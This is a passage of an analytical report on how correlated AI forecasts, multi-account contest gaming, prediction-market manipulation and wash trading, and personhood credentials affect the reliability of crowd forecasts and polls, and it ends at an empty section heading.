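How much a new participant improves a crowd's forecast depends on how far their forecast differs from the others, as well as on how accurate it is. When error is squared and the crowd's forecast is the average of its members' forecasts, the crowd's error equals the members' average error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose two people give an event 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. Their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is lower by 0.01, the variance of the two forecasts. If both had said 70%, adding the second person would not have changed the crowd's forecast or its score.

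Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared their errors (the probability minus the outcome). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of voices, the three models were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Any number of equally similar models would be equivalent to at most 1.3. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. At 0.2, three people are equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters.

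The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how many avoidable mistakes the models share. If three forecasters give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, they all have an error of −0.5 when it lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails, so their errors are perfectly correlated even though nobody has made a mistake. But chance doesn't easily explain why all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

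Questions with fixed answers avoid the problem of chance outcomes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The result shows how little a vote can help when voters make the same mistakes, though a tempting wrong option might attract people too.

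Newer models also make similar forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five models on 113 Metaculus questions and tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among them. The best combination had two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was third best alone, but excluding it lowered the score by about 1.7 points. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini, which were nearly interchangeable, lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, so the gain from mixing models may be smaller on new questions.

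Bots from different makers can also run on the same model. After the spring tournament, the ten highest-placed independent bot makers who answered a survey all said they used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the team of ten bots. Weak bots probably account for much of the gap, and the result shows why an organiser should weight entrants by their records instead of equally.

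### People who consult models

Even without bots, a tournament's forecasts could become less independent if its human participants all consulted the same chatbot. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those language models would have given, with a correlation of 0.20. But both were also moving towards the truth, and after Spiro controlled for that, the models' remaining influence was small and statistically insignificant.

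This is weak evidence that chatbots had no influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts made before November 2022 with the first ones made after 1 February 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots. Spiro could not tell which forecasters had used a chatbot. A direct test would compare the errors of people who consult a chatbot with those of people who don't, on the same questions.

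Mixing people with AI systems doesn't remove errors that both make. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year.

### Winning with 1,024 accounts

If only the top score wins a prize, one person can gain by entering many times. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Someone who knows nothing about the questions can use 1,024 accounts to submit each combination once, with every forecast at 0% or 100%, and exactly one account will get a perfect Brier score of 0. An excellent forecaster who gives every correct answer 90% scores 0.01 and loses.

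Fifty yes-or-no questions have more than a quadrillion possible combinations of answers, but the operator doesn't need to cover them all. Suppose the public crowd forecast has an average Brier score of 0.10 over the fifty questions, a total of 5. If the crowd forecast is 50% on ten of them, those ten contribute 2.5. The operator can copy the crowd on the other forty and use one account for each of the 1,024 combinations of answers to the ten, forecasting 0% or 100% on each question. One account will then average 0.05, half the crowd's score. Severe penalties for confident mistakes don't deter this, because the operator can abandon the losing accounts.

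The attack may have little effect on the crowd's estimate if the organiser uses the median. On each of the contest's ten questions, 512 of the fake accounts say 0% and 512 say 100%, so they cancel out and the median is still that of the honest participants. A simple mean would change much more. With 100 honest participants averaging 80%, it would fall to 53%. The winning account also does damage later if the organiser gives it extra weight for its apparently perfect record.

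### Rules for bots and prizes

The rules of Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allow one prize-eligible bot per user. Bots must work without human involvement and post their reasoning with every forecast, and their makers must be willing to share the code or describe how it works. Covering every combination of answers to ten yes/no questions would take 1,024 bots, which would have to post 10,240 explanations. Writing that many would once have been a serious obstacle, but a language model can do it cheaply. Inspecting the winner's code is a better safeguard, since a program that picks answers without doing any research should be easy to recognise. The limit on prizes works only if Metaculus can tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

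A tournament that accepts declared bots gives people a legitimate way to enter them. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, quotes the rules of a 2026 contest, which invited people to create a bot account "in addition to your regular Metaculus account". A declared bot is not a fake participant, and the organiser can rank it separately or limit the combined weight of bots that run on the same model. Metaculus also hides the Pros' forecasts during its bot tournaments so that bots can't copy them.

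Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a different way to award the prize in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Their rule holds a lottery for each question. With n entrants, and scores from 0 to 1 where higher is better, an entrant's chance of winning the lottery is

(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others).

Whoever wins the most lotteries gets the prize. An entrant's chance of winning each lottery rises in proportion to their score, so if the score rewards honesty and the events are independent, the lottery rewards honesty too. Entrants then no longer gain by exaggerating their forecasts in the hope of a lucky top score.

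The rule does not stop someone from entering many times. In the example with 1,024 fake accounts and 100 honest people, if the honest entrants have an average Brier score of 0.10 (0.90 on the lottery's scale), the perfect account has only about a 0.13% chance of winning each lottery, but the operator's accounts together have about an 88% chance. Each extra account raises the operator's chance of winning, so a randomised prize still needs a limit of one account per person.

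It is unclear whether anyone has used language models to attack a tournament this way. Metaculus and ForecastBench compare declared AI entrants with known human forecasters, so their results would not reveal somebody secretly running a thousand accounts.

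## Prediction markets and the cost of moving a price

In a forecasting tournament with one prize, 1,024 accounts give a cheat 1,024 chances of winning. Extra accounts don't directly help him move the price in a prediction market, because the price depends on how much money traders stake, not on how many traders there are. He can still use them to make a market look busy or to hide who is buying.

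### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a Yes contract, which pays $1 if an event happens, costs 60 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 10 cents per contract, so she buys and pushes the price up, while one who puts it at 50% buys No contracts at 40 cents and pushes the price down. If nobody wants to trade further at 60 cents, observers read the price as a 60% probability. This figure is roughly an average of the traders' beliefs, with more weight on those who stake more money.

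The exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, which list the prices at which traders have offered to buy and sell. A large buyer takes the cheapest offers first and then has to pay more. A market with many offers near the current price is called liquid, and moving its price is expensive.

Some markets use an automated market maker instead, a program that will always sell contracts at a price given by a formula. In the logarithmic version, which the economist Robin Hanson devised, the price of a Yes contract after the program has sold y Yes and n No contracts is

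e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where b sets the liquidity. Raising the price from p to r costs b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)). With b = 100, going from 50% to 70% costs 100 × ln(0.5/0.3), or about $51, and the buyer gets about 85 contracts. If the true chance is still 50%, those contracts are worth about $42 on average, so the expected loss is about $9.

The formula contains only the starting and final prices. If a thousand accounts split the purchase, each starts at the price where the previous one stopped, and their payments of about five cents each add up to the same $51.

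| Price pushed from 50% to | Cost | Expected loss if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $10.54 | $0.50 |
| 60% | $22.31 | $2.04 |
| 70% | $51.08 | $8.72 |
| 90% | $160.94 | $51.08 |

The manipulator's expected loss is also the expected profit of whoever pushes the price back to 50%. This is the main reason to expect markets to resist manipulation. If the manipulator pushes the price to 70% ten times and other traders undo it each time, he loses about $87 on average. But correcting a small push earns very little. Halving the size of a push cuts the expected profit to about a quarter, and correcting a five-point push earns only 50 cents on average.

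### What extra accounts can do

One person can make a bet look like popular opinion by splitting it across many accounts. In October 2024, when Polymarket gave Donald Trump a 60.1% chance of winning the presidency, Fortune (2024) reported signs of manipulation and said that four accounts had flooded the market with bets on him. Polymarket later said that a single French trader controlled all four. Experts interviewed for CoinDesk's *U.S. Election Betting* (2024) saw little or no evidence of manipulation, and the trader said he had bet on Trump because he thought the polls were wrong. He made a large profit when Trump won. Splitting a bet can be an ordinary way to avoid alerting other traders, but it still misled anyone who counted the accounts as separate opinions.

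Extra accounts can also get round limits on how much one person may stake. Kalshi allowed stakes of up to $25,000 when it started in 2021, according to Molly White's newsletter *Citation Needed*, so somebody with $1 million to bet would have needed 40 accounts. In this case, splitting the money does let the bettor move the price further, because a single account could not have staked it all.

Finally, an operator can flood the comments and news that traders read. If real traders believe the messages, their trades move the price, so he can use their money instead of his own. Michigan Public describes growing concern about viral social media campaigns intended to sway betting markets. So far there is little evidence of large effects. Kalshi's price for Karen Bass rose by only about two cents after Median's invented poll.

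### Wash trading on Polymarket

In November 2024, two Polymarket accounts called MAY175 and MAY176 passed the same 7,291 contracts back and forth 90 times in half an hour. They stopped when an outsider's order apparently interrupted them. They belonged to a group of 200 similarly named accounts that traded contracts worth $113 million, almost entirely with one another, and lost $57.86 in total.

The example comes from *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, a Columbia University study by Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026). They examined every trade on Polymarket's order books from November 2022 to October 2025. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, which shows the accounts involved but not their owners.

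The researchers first gave each account a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its trading that took place in markets where it had closed out a position at least once. Wash traders close out positions to reuse their money, but honest traders also do it to lock in a gain, so the researchers then adjusted the scores using each account's trading partners. An account's new score was half its original score plus half the average score of its partners, weighted by how much it traded with each. An account that starts at 1 but trades with accounts scoring 0.2 falls to 0.6, while one that trades only with others scoring 1 stays at 1. The researchers repeated this adjustment until the scores settled, after twelve rounds.

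They then chose the cutoff for each market that best separated the suspicious accounts from the rest, and flagged trades in which both accounts scored above it. If, at every permitted cutoff, the suspicious accounts did more than a tenth of their trading with the rest, the program flagged nothing in that market.

It flagged about 24% of all contracts ever traded on Polymarket. The share reached nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% in the summer of 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the flagged share was 45% for sports, 17% for elections, 12% for other politics and 3% for cryptocurrency prices.

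These are shares of contracts traded, not of money spent. The volume Polymarket displays is also a count of contracts, despite its dollar sign. A trader with $100 can buy 100,000 contracts at a tenth of a cent each and pass them between two accounts ten times, which adds "$1 million" to the volume. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, traders exchanged 326.5 million contracts for only $2.6 million, and the program flagged 98.5% of that volume.

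Nobody knows for certain which trades were fake, so the figures are estimates. With a single cutoff for all markets, the estimates ranged from 18% to 29%, depending on how strict the cutoff was. The researchers also looked for groups of accounts that sent money directly to one another or had similar names and trading records. The program flagged almost all the trading within some of these groups, but only 9% in a group of 890 accounts and none in another of 1,816. It also flagged nothing in the main markets on the 2024 presidential election, where the research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that a third of the volume was fake. This is weak evidence that those markets were free of fake trading, because no cutoff had separated the suspicious accounts from the rest well enough.

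Most of this trading was probably not an attempt to move prices. Polymarket had no transaction fees, and many users expected it to launch its own cryptocurrency and give some to its most active traders. The largest group had 109,142 accounts and lost about 59 cents per account, a small loss for a chance at that reward. Ordinary scripts could have made all these trades without a language model.

Wash trading can still mislead people about a price. Polymarket's home page ranks markets by their volume over the past day, and readers tend to assume that a busy market draws on a larger crowd. Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. Sirolly and colleagues suggest relying more on open interest, the value of outstanding contracts. Passing the same contracts around doesn't increase open interest, so a manipulator would have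 to leave more money in the market to inflate it.

### Experiments on moving prices

Early research suggested that markets recover quickly from manipulation. In a 1998 study, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders to push the price up, but the other traders allowed for this and the price remained as accurate as before. Attempts to manipulate real election markets go back at least to the early twentieth century, when American politicians bet on themselves to look stronger. A 2004 review by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that such attempts had little effect beyond a short adjustment period.

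But Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter found in 2013 that manipulators with enough money could ruin a laboratory market's forecasts and mislead people who relied on them. The historical cases are also hard to interpret because nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulation.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold to three groups between December 2023 and April 2024. Manifold had about 10,000 active users, who traded in a currency they could convert into donations to charity. The researchers raised the price by five points in the first group, lowered it by five in the second and left the third alone. The gap between the first two groups started at about 10 points and shrank to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days.

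More than half the effect therefore remained two months later. This is the best evidence that small trades can have lasting effects on prices, but the markets were small, with 27 traders each on average, and the researchers left out any market that would have cost more than $2 to move. If a price started near 50%, anyone who reversed the push could expect to earn about ten cents at most.

The gap after a week was 4.9 points in markets that had recently been busy and 8.1 in the others. It was 5.3 points where Metaculus had the same question and 7.7 where it didn't, although that difference could be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi think traders treat the price as information. Suppose a trader thinks the chance is 50%, sees a price of 70% and gives the price a weight of 80%. She now puts the chance at 66% and will not push the price below that. An independent forecast on another site gives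 her a reason to trust the price less.

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment between December 2024 and February 2025 in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Within six days, prices had again moved only part of the way back. Real money alone was not enough to make traders fully correct the prices, though $16 gives them little incentive to do so.

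### Thin political markets in 2026

Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, entered the race for governor of California early in 2026. A Polymarket account called Fine-Tributary spent more than $44,000 on contracts that he would win, and the price reached 96%. Polls put his support at about 4%, which isn't the same as a 4% chance of winning, but none suggested he was nearly certain to win. Other traders bet against him and the price gradually fell. By then the New York Post and the California Post had reported a surge of support, according to Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai newspaper whose article draws on Bloomberg's reporting. It is unclear whether Fine-Tributary wanted to create that impression or just made a bad bet.

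One account doesn't fully explain Mahan's high price. San José Spotlight reported that he also reached 13% on Kalshi, in a market with $4 million of bets, ahead of Tom Steyer at 10%. Steyer was polling better than Mahan, but some traders may have had good reasons to expect Mahan to rise. A price that disagrees with the polls isn't by itself evidence of manipulation.

Smaller sums may be enough to move prices in other markets. CNN's Harry Enten discussed who would be the next Speaker of the House using a Kalshi market in which people had traded only $16,000. Bangkokbiznews reports that a few hundred dollars could move such a price by ten points, an estimate based on the order books of similarly sized markets rather than on an actual case. By comparison, Cryptonewz's *Coinbase's Armstrong Made Prediction Markets Look 'Fun.'* (2025) estimates that moving the price of New York's mayoral race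 by ten points would have cost roughly $1 million. Baird-Remba's *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* (2026) reports that contracts on financial events can also have low liquidity.

The reassuring studies and the worrying ones are compatible. A racetrack has many bettors watching the odds, and every bet settles within minutes. In a quiet political market, nobody may be watching, and a trader who notices a mistake may have to wait months to be paid. If somebody pushes a price from 50% to 55%, the first No contract costs 45 cents and is worth 50, an expected gain of 11%. That is an excellent return on a race this afternoon, but over two years it is about 5.4% a year, with an even chance of losing the whole stake. A push to 96% is much more profitable to correct, which may be why Mahan's price fell while Rasooly and Rozzi's five-point pushes lasted.

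A manipulator who only wants publicity doesn't need the price to last, because he can take a screenshot at the peak. Matthew Wein, a former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, warns that thin markets can give people with money "disproportionate narrative power", in a piece quoted in DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*. Campaigns already advertise their odds. Eric Swalwell cited his position on Kalshi when he was running for governor of California. After Spencer Pratt came third in the first round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, some of his supporters pointed to his earlier high odds as evidence of fraud, a misuse that is possible even when nobody has manipulated the price.

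Kalshi told Fortune (2026) that traders limit manipulation by betting on the correct outcome, and that events it prices at 60% happen nearly 60% of the time. That record is good evidence about its prices in general but weak evidence about any one of them. If one in every hundred markets priced at 60% had a true chance of only 40%, the events would still happen 59.8% of the time overall.

### AI trading agents

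A program that trades its owner's money through one account is not a fake participant, even if it makes thousands of trades a day. Wash trading also doesn't require a program, since two people can do it by passing contracts back and forth by hand. Many legitimate programs are market makers, which offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. They open and close positions constantly, so Sirolly and colleagues also had to look at who each account traded with.

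Rasooly and Rozzi say that bots did a large portion of the trading on Manifold, but they give no figure and don't distinguish language models from simpler programs. There is also no reliable figure for AI agents' share of trading on Kalshi or Polymarket, or for their profits. A blockchain shows that an account bought 500 contracts, but not whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model made the decision.

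Some programs clearly correct prices. On Polymarket, separate markets may cover each candidate in the same election. If the Yes contracts for all possible winners cost 97 cents in total, anyone who buys one of each is sure to make three cents. Sirolly and colleagues note that such opportunities tend to vanish quickly. But these trades only make the prices consistent with one another, which doesn't help if traders have overestimated one candidate and underestimated another.

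An AI agent could correct that kind of error if its forecasts were better than the price. An agent that copied the price would have no reason to trade, since it would expect to gain nothing. But a market full of agents that form their own views while relying heavily on the price, like the trader who moved from 50% to 66%, would leave most of a manipulation in place. Agents running on similar models could also make the same mistakes, as the models in forecasting tests do, and all bet in the same direction. A thousand of them with $100 each could then move a price as far as one trader with $100,000, even if nobody had planned it.

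Researchers could test which effect is stronger by pushing prices at random, as Rasooly and Rozzi did, and recording whether accounts known to belong to AI agents trade against the push or with it.

### The rules

The US Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 prohibits both wash trading and price manipulation. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces it, counts a trade as a wash trade if it looks like a purchase or sale but involves no market risk and no change in the trader's position. Using a program to trade is legal, and so is taking a large position because one believes in it. To prove manipulation, a regulator therefore has to show what the trader intended, but it can often prove wash trading by showing who owned the accounts.

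That is easier on an exchange that checks its customers' identities, as Kalshi does. When Kalshi began rewarding people for trading volume in September 2025, it excluded contracts priced below 3 cents or above 97, which ruled out the cheapest way to inflate volume. It also bans candidates from trading on their own races. On 31 August 2026 it announced a fine and a three-year suspension for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate for Congress in North Carolina, for doing so.

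The CFTC fined Polymarket $1.4 million in 2022 for offering unregistered contracts and ordered it to stop. Polymarket moved its exchange overseas and barred Americans, although they could still get in by disguising their location. It later bought a licensed exchange to return to the United States. When Sirolly and colleagues wrote their paper, the overseas exchange still did not check identities. Since April 2023 it had stopped accounts from trading with themselves, but a user could get round this by opening a second account.

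Fees would discourage wash trading even without identity checks. A fee of 0.1% of the value traded would have charged the 200 MAY accounts about $113,000, when they actually lost $57.86. But a fee also makes it less profitable to correct small errors in the price, so it may make trading volume a better measure of real activity while making forecasts slightly worse.

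## Proving that a participant is one real person

Rules against second accounts, like those at Metaculus and Polymarket, can't stop someone from secretly opening one. Douceur argues that only a trusted authority could reliably enforce a limit of one identity per person. If that authority recorded everyone's name, it could also trace who wrote what.

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. Each person could hold only one, which would make it much harder for one person to pose as a thousand. It would do less to stop people from renting out their credentials, and about 16 rented credentials could be enough to reverse a close poll.

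### How a credential works

Suppose Ana shows her passport to an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks that nobody has already enrolled with that passport. Ana's phone then creates two linked numbers, a private key that only she holds and a public key that the issuer adds to its list of valid keys. The issuer has to mark the passport as used but doesn't have to record which key went with it.

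When Ana joins a survey site, her phone proves that it holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which. This is a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. A simple example uses a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Anyone who sees the colours can always answer correctly, but guessing would work 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

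With this proof alone, Ana could enter as often as she liked, because the site couldn't distinguish her second visit from a stranger's first. Her phone therefore also computes a pseudonym for that site. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, give a formula that amounts to

pseudonym = F(s, site, i),

where s is a secret number tied to the credential, i is a counter, and F is a function whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know s. If the site allows one account per person, i has to be 1, and a second attempt by Ana produces a pseudonym that the site already has. Letting i be 1, 2 or 3 would allow her three accounts. At another site, F gives her an unrelated-looking pseudonym, so the two sites can't tell from their records that they share a user. The zero-knowledge proof covers this calculation too, so Ana can't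 invent a pseudonym.

Mayrhofer and colleagues define the privacy requirement with a game. A site collects pseudonyms from Alice and Bob, then a coin toss decides which of them sends it a new one. The scheme passes if the site can't tell who sent the new pseudonym noticeably better than by chance, even with the issuer's help.

A pollster could put the name of each survey into the formula instead of the site's address. Ana could then answer each survey once, and nobody could use the pseudonyms to connect her answers in March with those in April. But the pollster would lose the history that helps it spot dishonest members, so a panel would probably prefer one lasting pseudonym for each person.

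Adler and colleagues based the proposal on their belief that AI in 2024 could neither pass as a person offline nor break the best cryptography. The cryptography may need replacing over time. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that, with one simple version of the formula, an efficient quantum computer could link pseudonyms people had used years earlier.

### Passports, irises, friends and meetings

The cryptography can't correct mistakes made at enrolment. Somebody who tricks the issuer into enrolling him ten times gets ten perfectly valid credentials.

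Identity checks can start with government documents because states already try to register each person once. Many passports contain a chip with signed data that software can check. Photographs of documents are much weaker evidence. Biometric Update reported in January 2026 that criminals could buy an ID scan with a matching selfie for the price of a takeaway meal, and that others were using software to fool live video checks. According to Adler and colleagues, around 850 million people have no official identity document.

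Iris scans work for nearly everyone, but the issuer has to compare each newcomer with everybody already enrolled, so even tiny error rates add up. If two different people's irises matched by mistake once in a billion comparisons, a system with 17 million people enrolled would wrongly turn away about 1.7% of newcomers, and one with a billion enrolled would turn away about 63%. Requiring a closer match before rejecting anyone would reduce these errors, but it would also let more people enrol twice.

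Issuers can also have a few trusted members vouch for people they know, who then vouch for others. This is fairly good evidence that someone exists but weaker evidence that he has enrolled only once, since his colleagues and his football team could each vouch for him under a different name. Proof of Humanity, which uses vouching, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

In-person events rely on nobody being able to be in two places at once. Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties" in 2008. Everyone who wants a credential goes to one of many halls at the same hour, the organisers close the doors, and each person gets one credential on the way out, without having to give a name. This meets Douceur's condition that the tests happen at the same time, but people who are ill, at work or far from a hall have to wait for the next event, and a dishonest organiser could hand out extra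 credentials.

Adler and colleagues want sites to accept personhood credentials from several issuers, so that people who distrust one can use another. This loosens the limit of one account per person. If a site accepts three issuers that don't compare their lists of credential holders, each person can open three accounts, and six people can supply 18 fake participants.

### Europe's identity wallet

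The EU's digital identity wallet is a phone app for storing official documents such as identity cards and driving licences. It could also be a basis for personhood credentials. Member states are supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in mid-September that only three of the 27 had done so. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

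The wallet would not automatically limit people to one account per site. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe a goal of letting people have several pseudonyms at the same site, for example to separate family purchases from business orders, and a strict limit is optional in their design. Member states voted on technical rules on 18 June 2026. Afterward, the Austrian campaign group epicenter.works, which published *The Law Cannot Fix What Technology Has Broken*, said it had lost on the right to use pseudonyms and on protection from tracking. But it won a requirement for registration certificates, which should help stop companies from asking for more data than they need.

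EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, considers it important that nobody can link a person's transactions, even if issuers and websites share their records. An ordinary digital signature allows such linking because it is a unique number that every website sees. HPI, a German computer science institute, describes a workaround in which the issuer gives each person a batch of credentials with different signatures. If the wallet uses each credential only once, websites can't link the transactions by comparing signatures. But the issuer knows who received each credential, so it can still identify the person if a website shares its records. Zero-knowledge proofs would prevent this, but a German wallet proposal published by BMI, the interior ministry, left them out.

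### World and its Orbs

The best-known private issuer is World, formerly Worldcoin. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company that led its development. Adler and two of his co-authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, which states that it does not endorse World or any other system.

People enrol by looking into an Orb, a device that photographs their eyes and face. According to World's own description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb turns the images into a code and checks that the person hasn't already enrolled. It then sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copies.

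World had more than 1.7 million sign-ups in 2023, according to Gizmodo, and announced 6 million in July 2024. By late 2025 it had about 17 million by its own count, or roughly one person in 500 worldwide. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that people still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human.

Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, says the $52 million is for expanding World's credential across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, describes new tools for banks. Pollsters could not yet require the credential without losing nearly all their respondents. If people with the credential were spread evenly around the world, a random sample of 1,600 people would include about three of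 them.

Some people enrolled for the money. In São Paulo, World offered about 600 reais ($105) in its cryptocurrency for an iris scan, according to Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025). The company said it scanned at least 400,000 residents between November 2024 and February 2025. One woman saw the offer as a chance to start investing in cryptocurrencies.

In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority banned such payments because they could compromise people's consent. Other authorities have objected to how World collects data. Kenya suspended enrolment in August 2023, and its High Court ordered the deletion of Kenyans' biometric data in May 2025. Spain's data protection agency ordered a temporary halt in March 2024. Later in 2024, Adler and colleagues noted that governments had lifted some of the earlier restrictions.

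### Renting a credential

A valid credential is evidence that a real person enrolled, but not that the same person is now answering the questions. If sites don't limit how often someone can use a credential, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to emerge, where people verify accounts and then hand them to an AI.

A similar trade already exists for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Bots pass the puzzles to human workers, who solve each one for a fraction of a cent. Renting a credential should cost more. One worker can solve many puzzles but can enter a given survey only once, so an attacker needs a different person for each fake participant.

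In the best-known report of a credential market, from 2023, the Chinese outlet BlockBeats found people in China buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and other countries for as little as $30, according to Gizmodo. World said the sellers were passing on verified accounts, not scans. Biometric Update pointed out that BlockBeats had not shown whether the scans were genuine or had worked, although World acknowledged several hundred cases of fraud. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT argues that a black market in verified accounts has weakened World's original purpose (EtherWorld, *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*).

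The $30 is a reported price for buying a credential. Renting one for a single survey should cost less, since the owner can rent it out again. A credential that reveals only personhood doesn't show where its holder lives, so one from Cambodia would work in an American poll unless the pollster also required proof of residence.

If renting one credential costs r, renting the 16 needed to erase a one-point lead in a typical poll costs 16r. One more would reverse the lead. The table compares this with the roughly 17,200 fake responses that would have produced a tie in the British vaping consultation.

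| Cost per fake | 16 fakes in a poll | 17,200 fakes in a consultation |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 (AI agent, no credential needed) | $0.80 | $860 |
| $5 (hypothetical rent) | $80 | $86,000 |
| $30 (reported purchase price) | $480 | $516,000 |
| $105 (payment for a scan in São Paulo) | $1,680 | $1.8 million |

Even if a credential cost only $5, it would make both attacks a hundred times more expensive. That might well protect a consultation, where the attacker would also have to recruit 17,200 people without any of them revealing the scheme. But $80 or even $480 is unlikely to deter someone determined to influence a poll.

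Inviting respondents from a panel helps less against rented credentials than against invented accounts. Suppose 1,000 members of a panel of 100,000 have agreed to rent out their credentials. A poll that invites 1,600 members at random would include about 16 of them, and the attacker would have to pay only those 16. He would need even fewer if he recruited supporters of the leading candidate, because each one who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Eight would be enough to erase the lead. Proof of personhood can't prevent this kind of bribery, because the respondents are real people.

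Issuers can make renting credentials less convenient. The EDPS recommends binding credentials to a secure chip in the owner's phone so that the owner can't send a copy to a buyer. But the owner could still approve a request from the attacker's software in a few seconds. Short expiry dates hinder people who buy credentials more than people who need one only for an afternoon.

Adler and colleagues point out that making lost credentials easy to recover also discourages people from buying them, because the seller can report the credential lost and have it cancelled. However, the replacement must produce the same pseudonyms as the original, or its owner could enter every survey twice. A site can ban the pseudonym of a rented account, but this matters to the owner only if he wants to use that site himself.

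The privacy protections make renting harder to detect. If the same thousand credentials are used in several companies' surveys, the companies can't discover this by comparing pseudonyms. They would have to look for shared devices or internet connections.

Some people will rent nothing out but will still let an AI answer for them, as panel members already can. Adler and colleagues consider verified delegation a potential benefit. For example, a marketplace could require a real person behind every AI assistant and suspend that person if the assistant committed fraud. This gives the marketplace someone to hold accountable, but a pollster needs to know what the person thinks.

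### Access, privacy and power

A consultation that required a credential would exclude everyone without one. Refugees often lack documents, and older people may struggle with the technology. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials optional and offering several ways to get one, but fake participants could then enter without one. A pollster could report verified and unverified respondents separately and investigate large differences. It shouldn't assume that unverified respondents are fake, since the people who refused to give Pew their names and addresses were more reliable than those who agreed.

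Critics also worry about surveillance. Adler and colleagues reply that without anonymous credentials, institutions overwhelmed by bots may demand legal identification, which would be worse for privacy. This is a good argument for anonymous credentials over passport checks, but only if governments and companies build them, and the disputes over the European wallet show that they may not. epicenter.works advises people not to use the wallet before it has been independently audited, and never to use it online where tracking is a concern. Even a well-designed credential would not stop websites from recognising people by their browsers. A dishonest site could also ask users to upload identity documents under the pretence of renewing their credentials.

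Issuers would gain considerable power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and any issuer could secretly create credentials for people who don't exist. Outsiders would find these fakes hard to detect because credential holders are anonymous for their own protection. Adding 16 false keys to a list of 17 million would not noticeably change the total. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and competition between issuers. Auditors could check whether the number of keys matches the number of enrolment records, although a corrupt issuer might forge the records too.

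People may speak less freely if they fear that a credential will reveal who they are. Others may dismiss people without a credential as bots. Adler and colleagues acknowledge both risks. Most users can't check the cryptography themselves, so even a sound design may not reassure them.

### Deposits, reputation and verified panels

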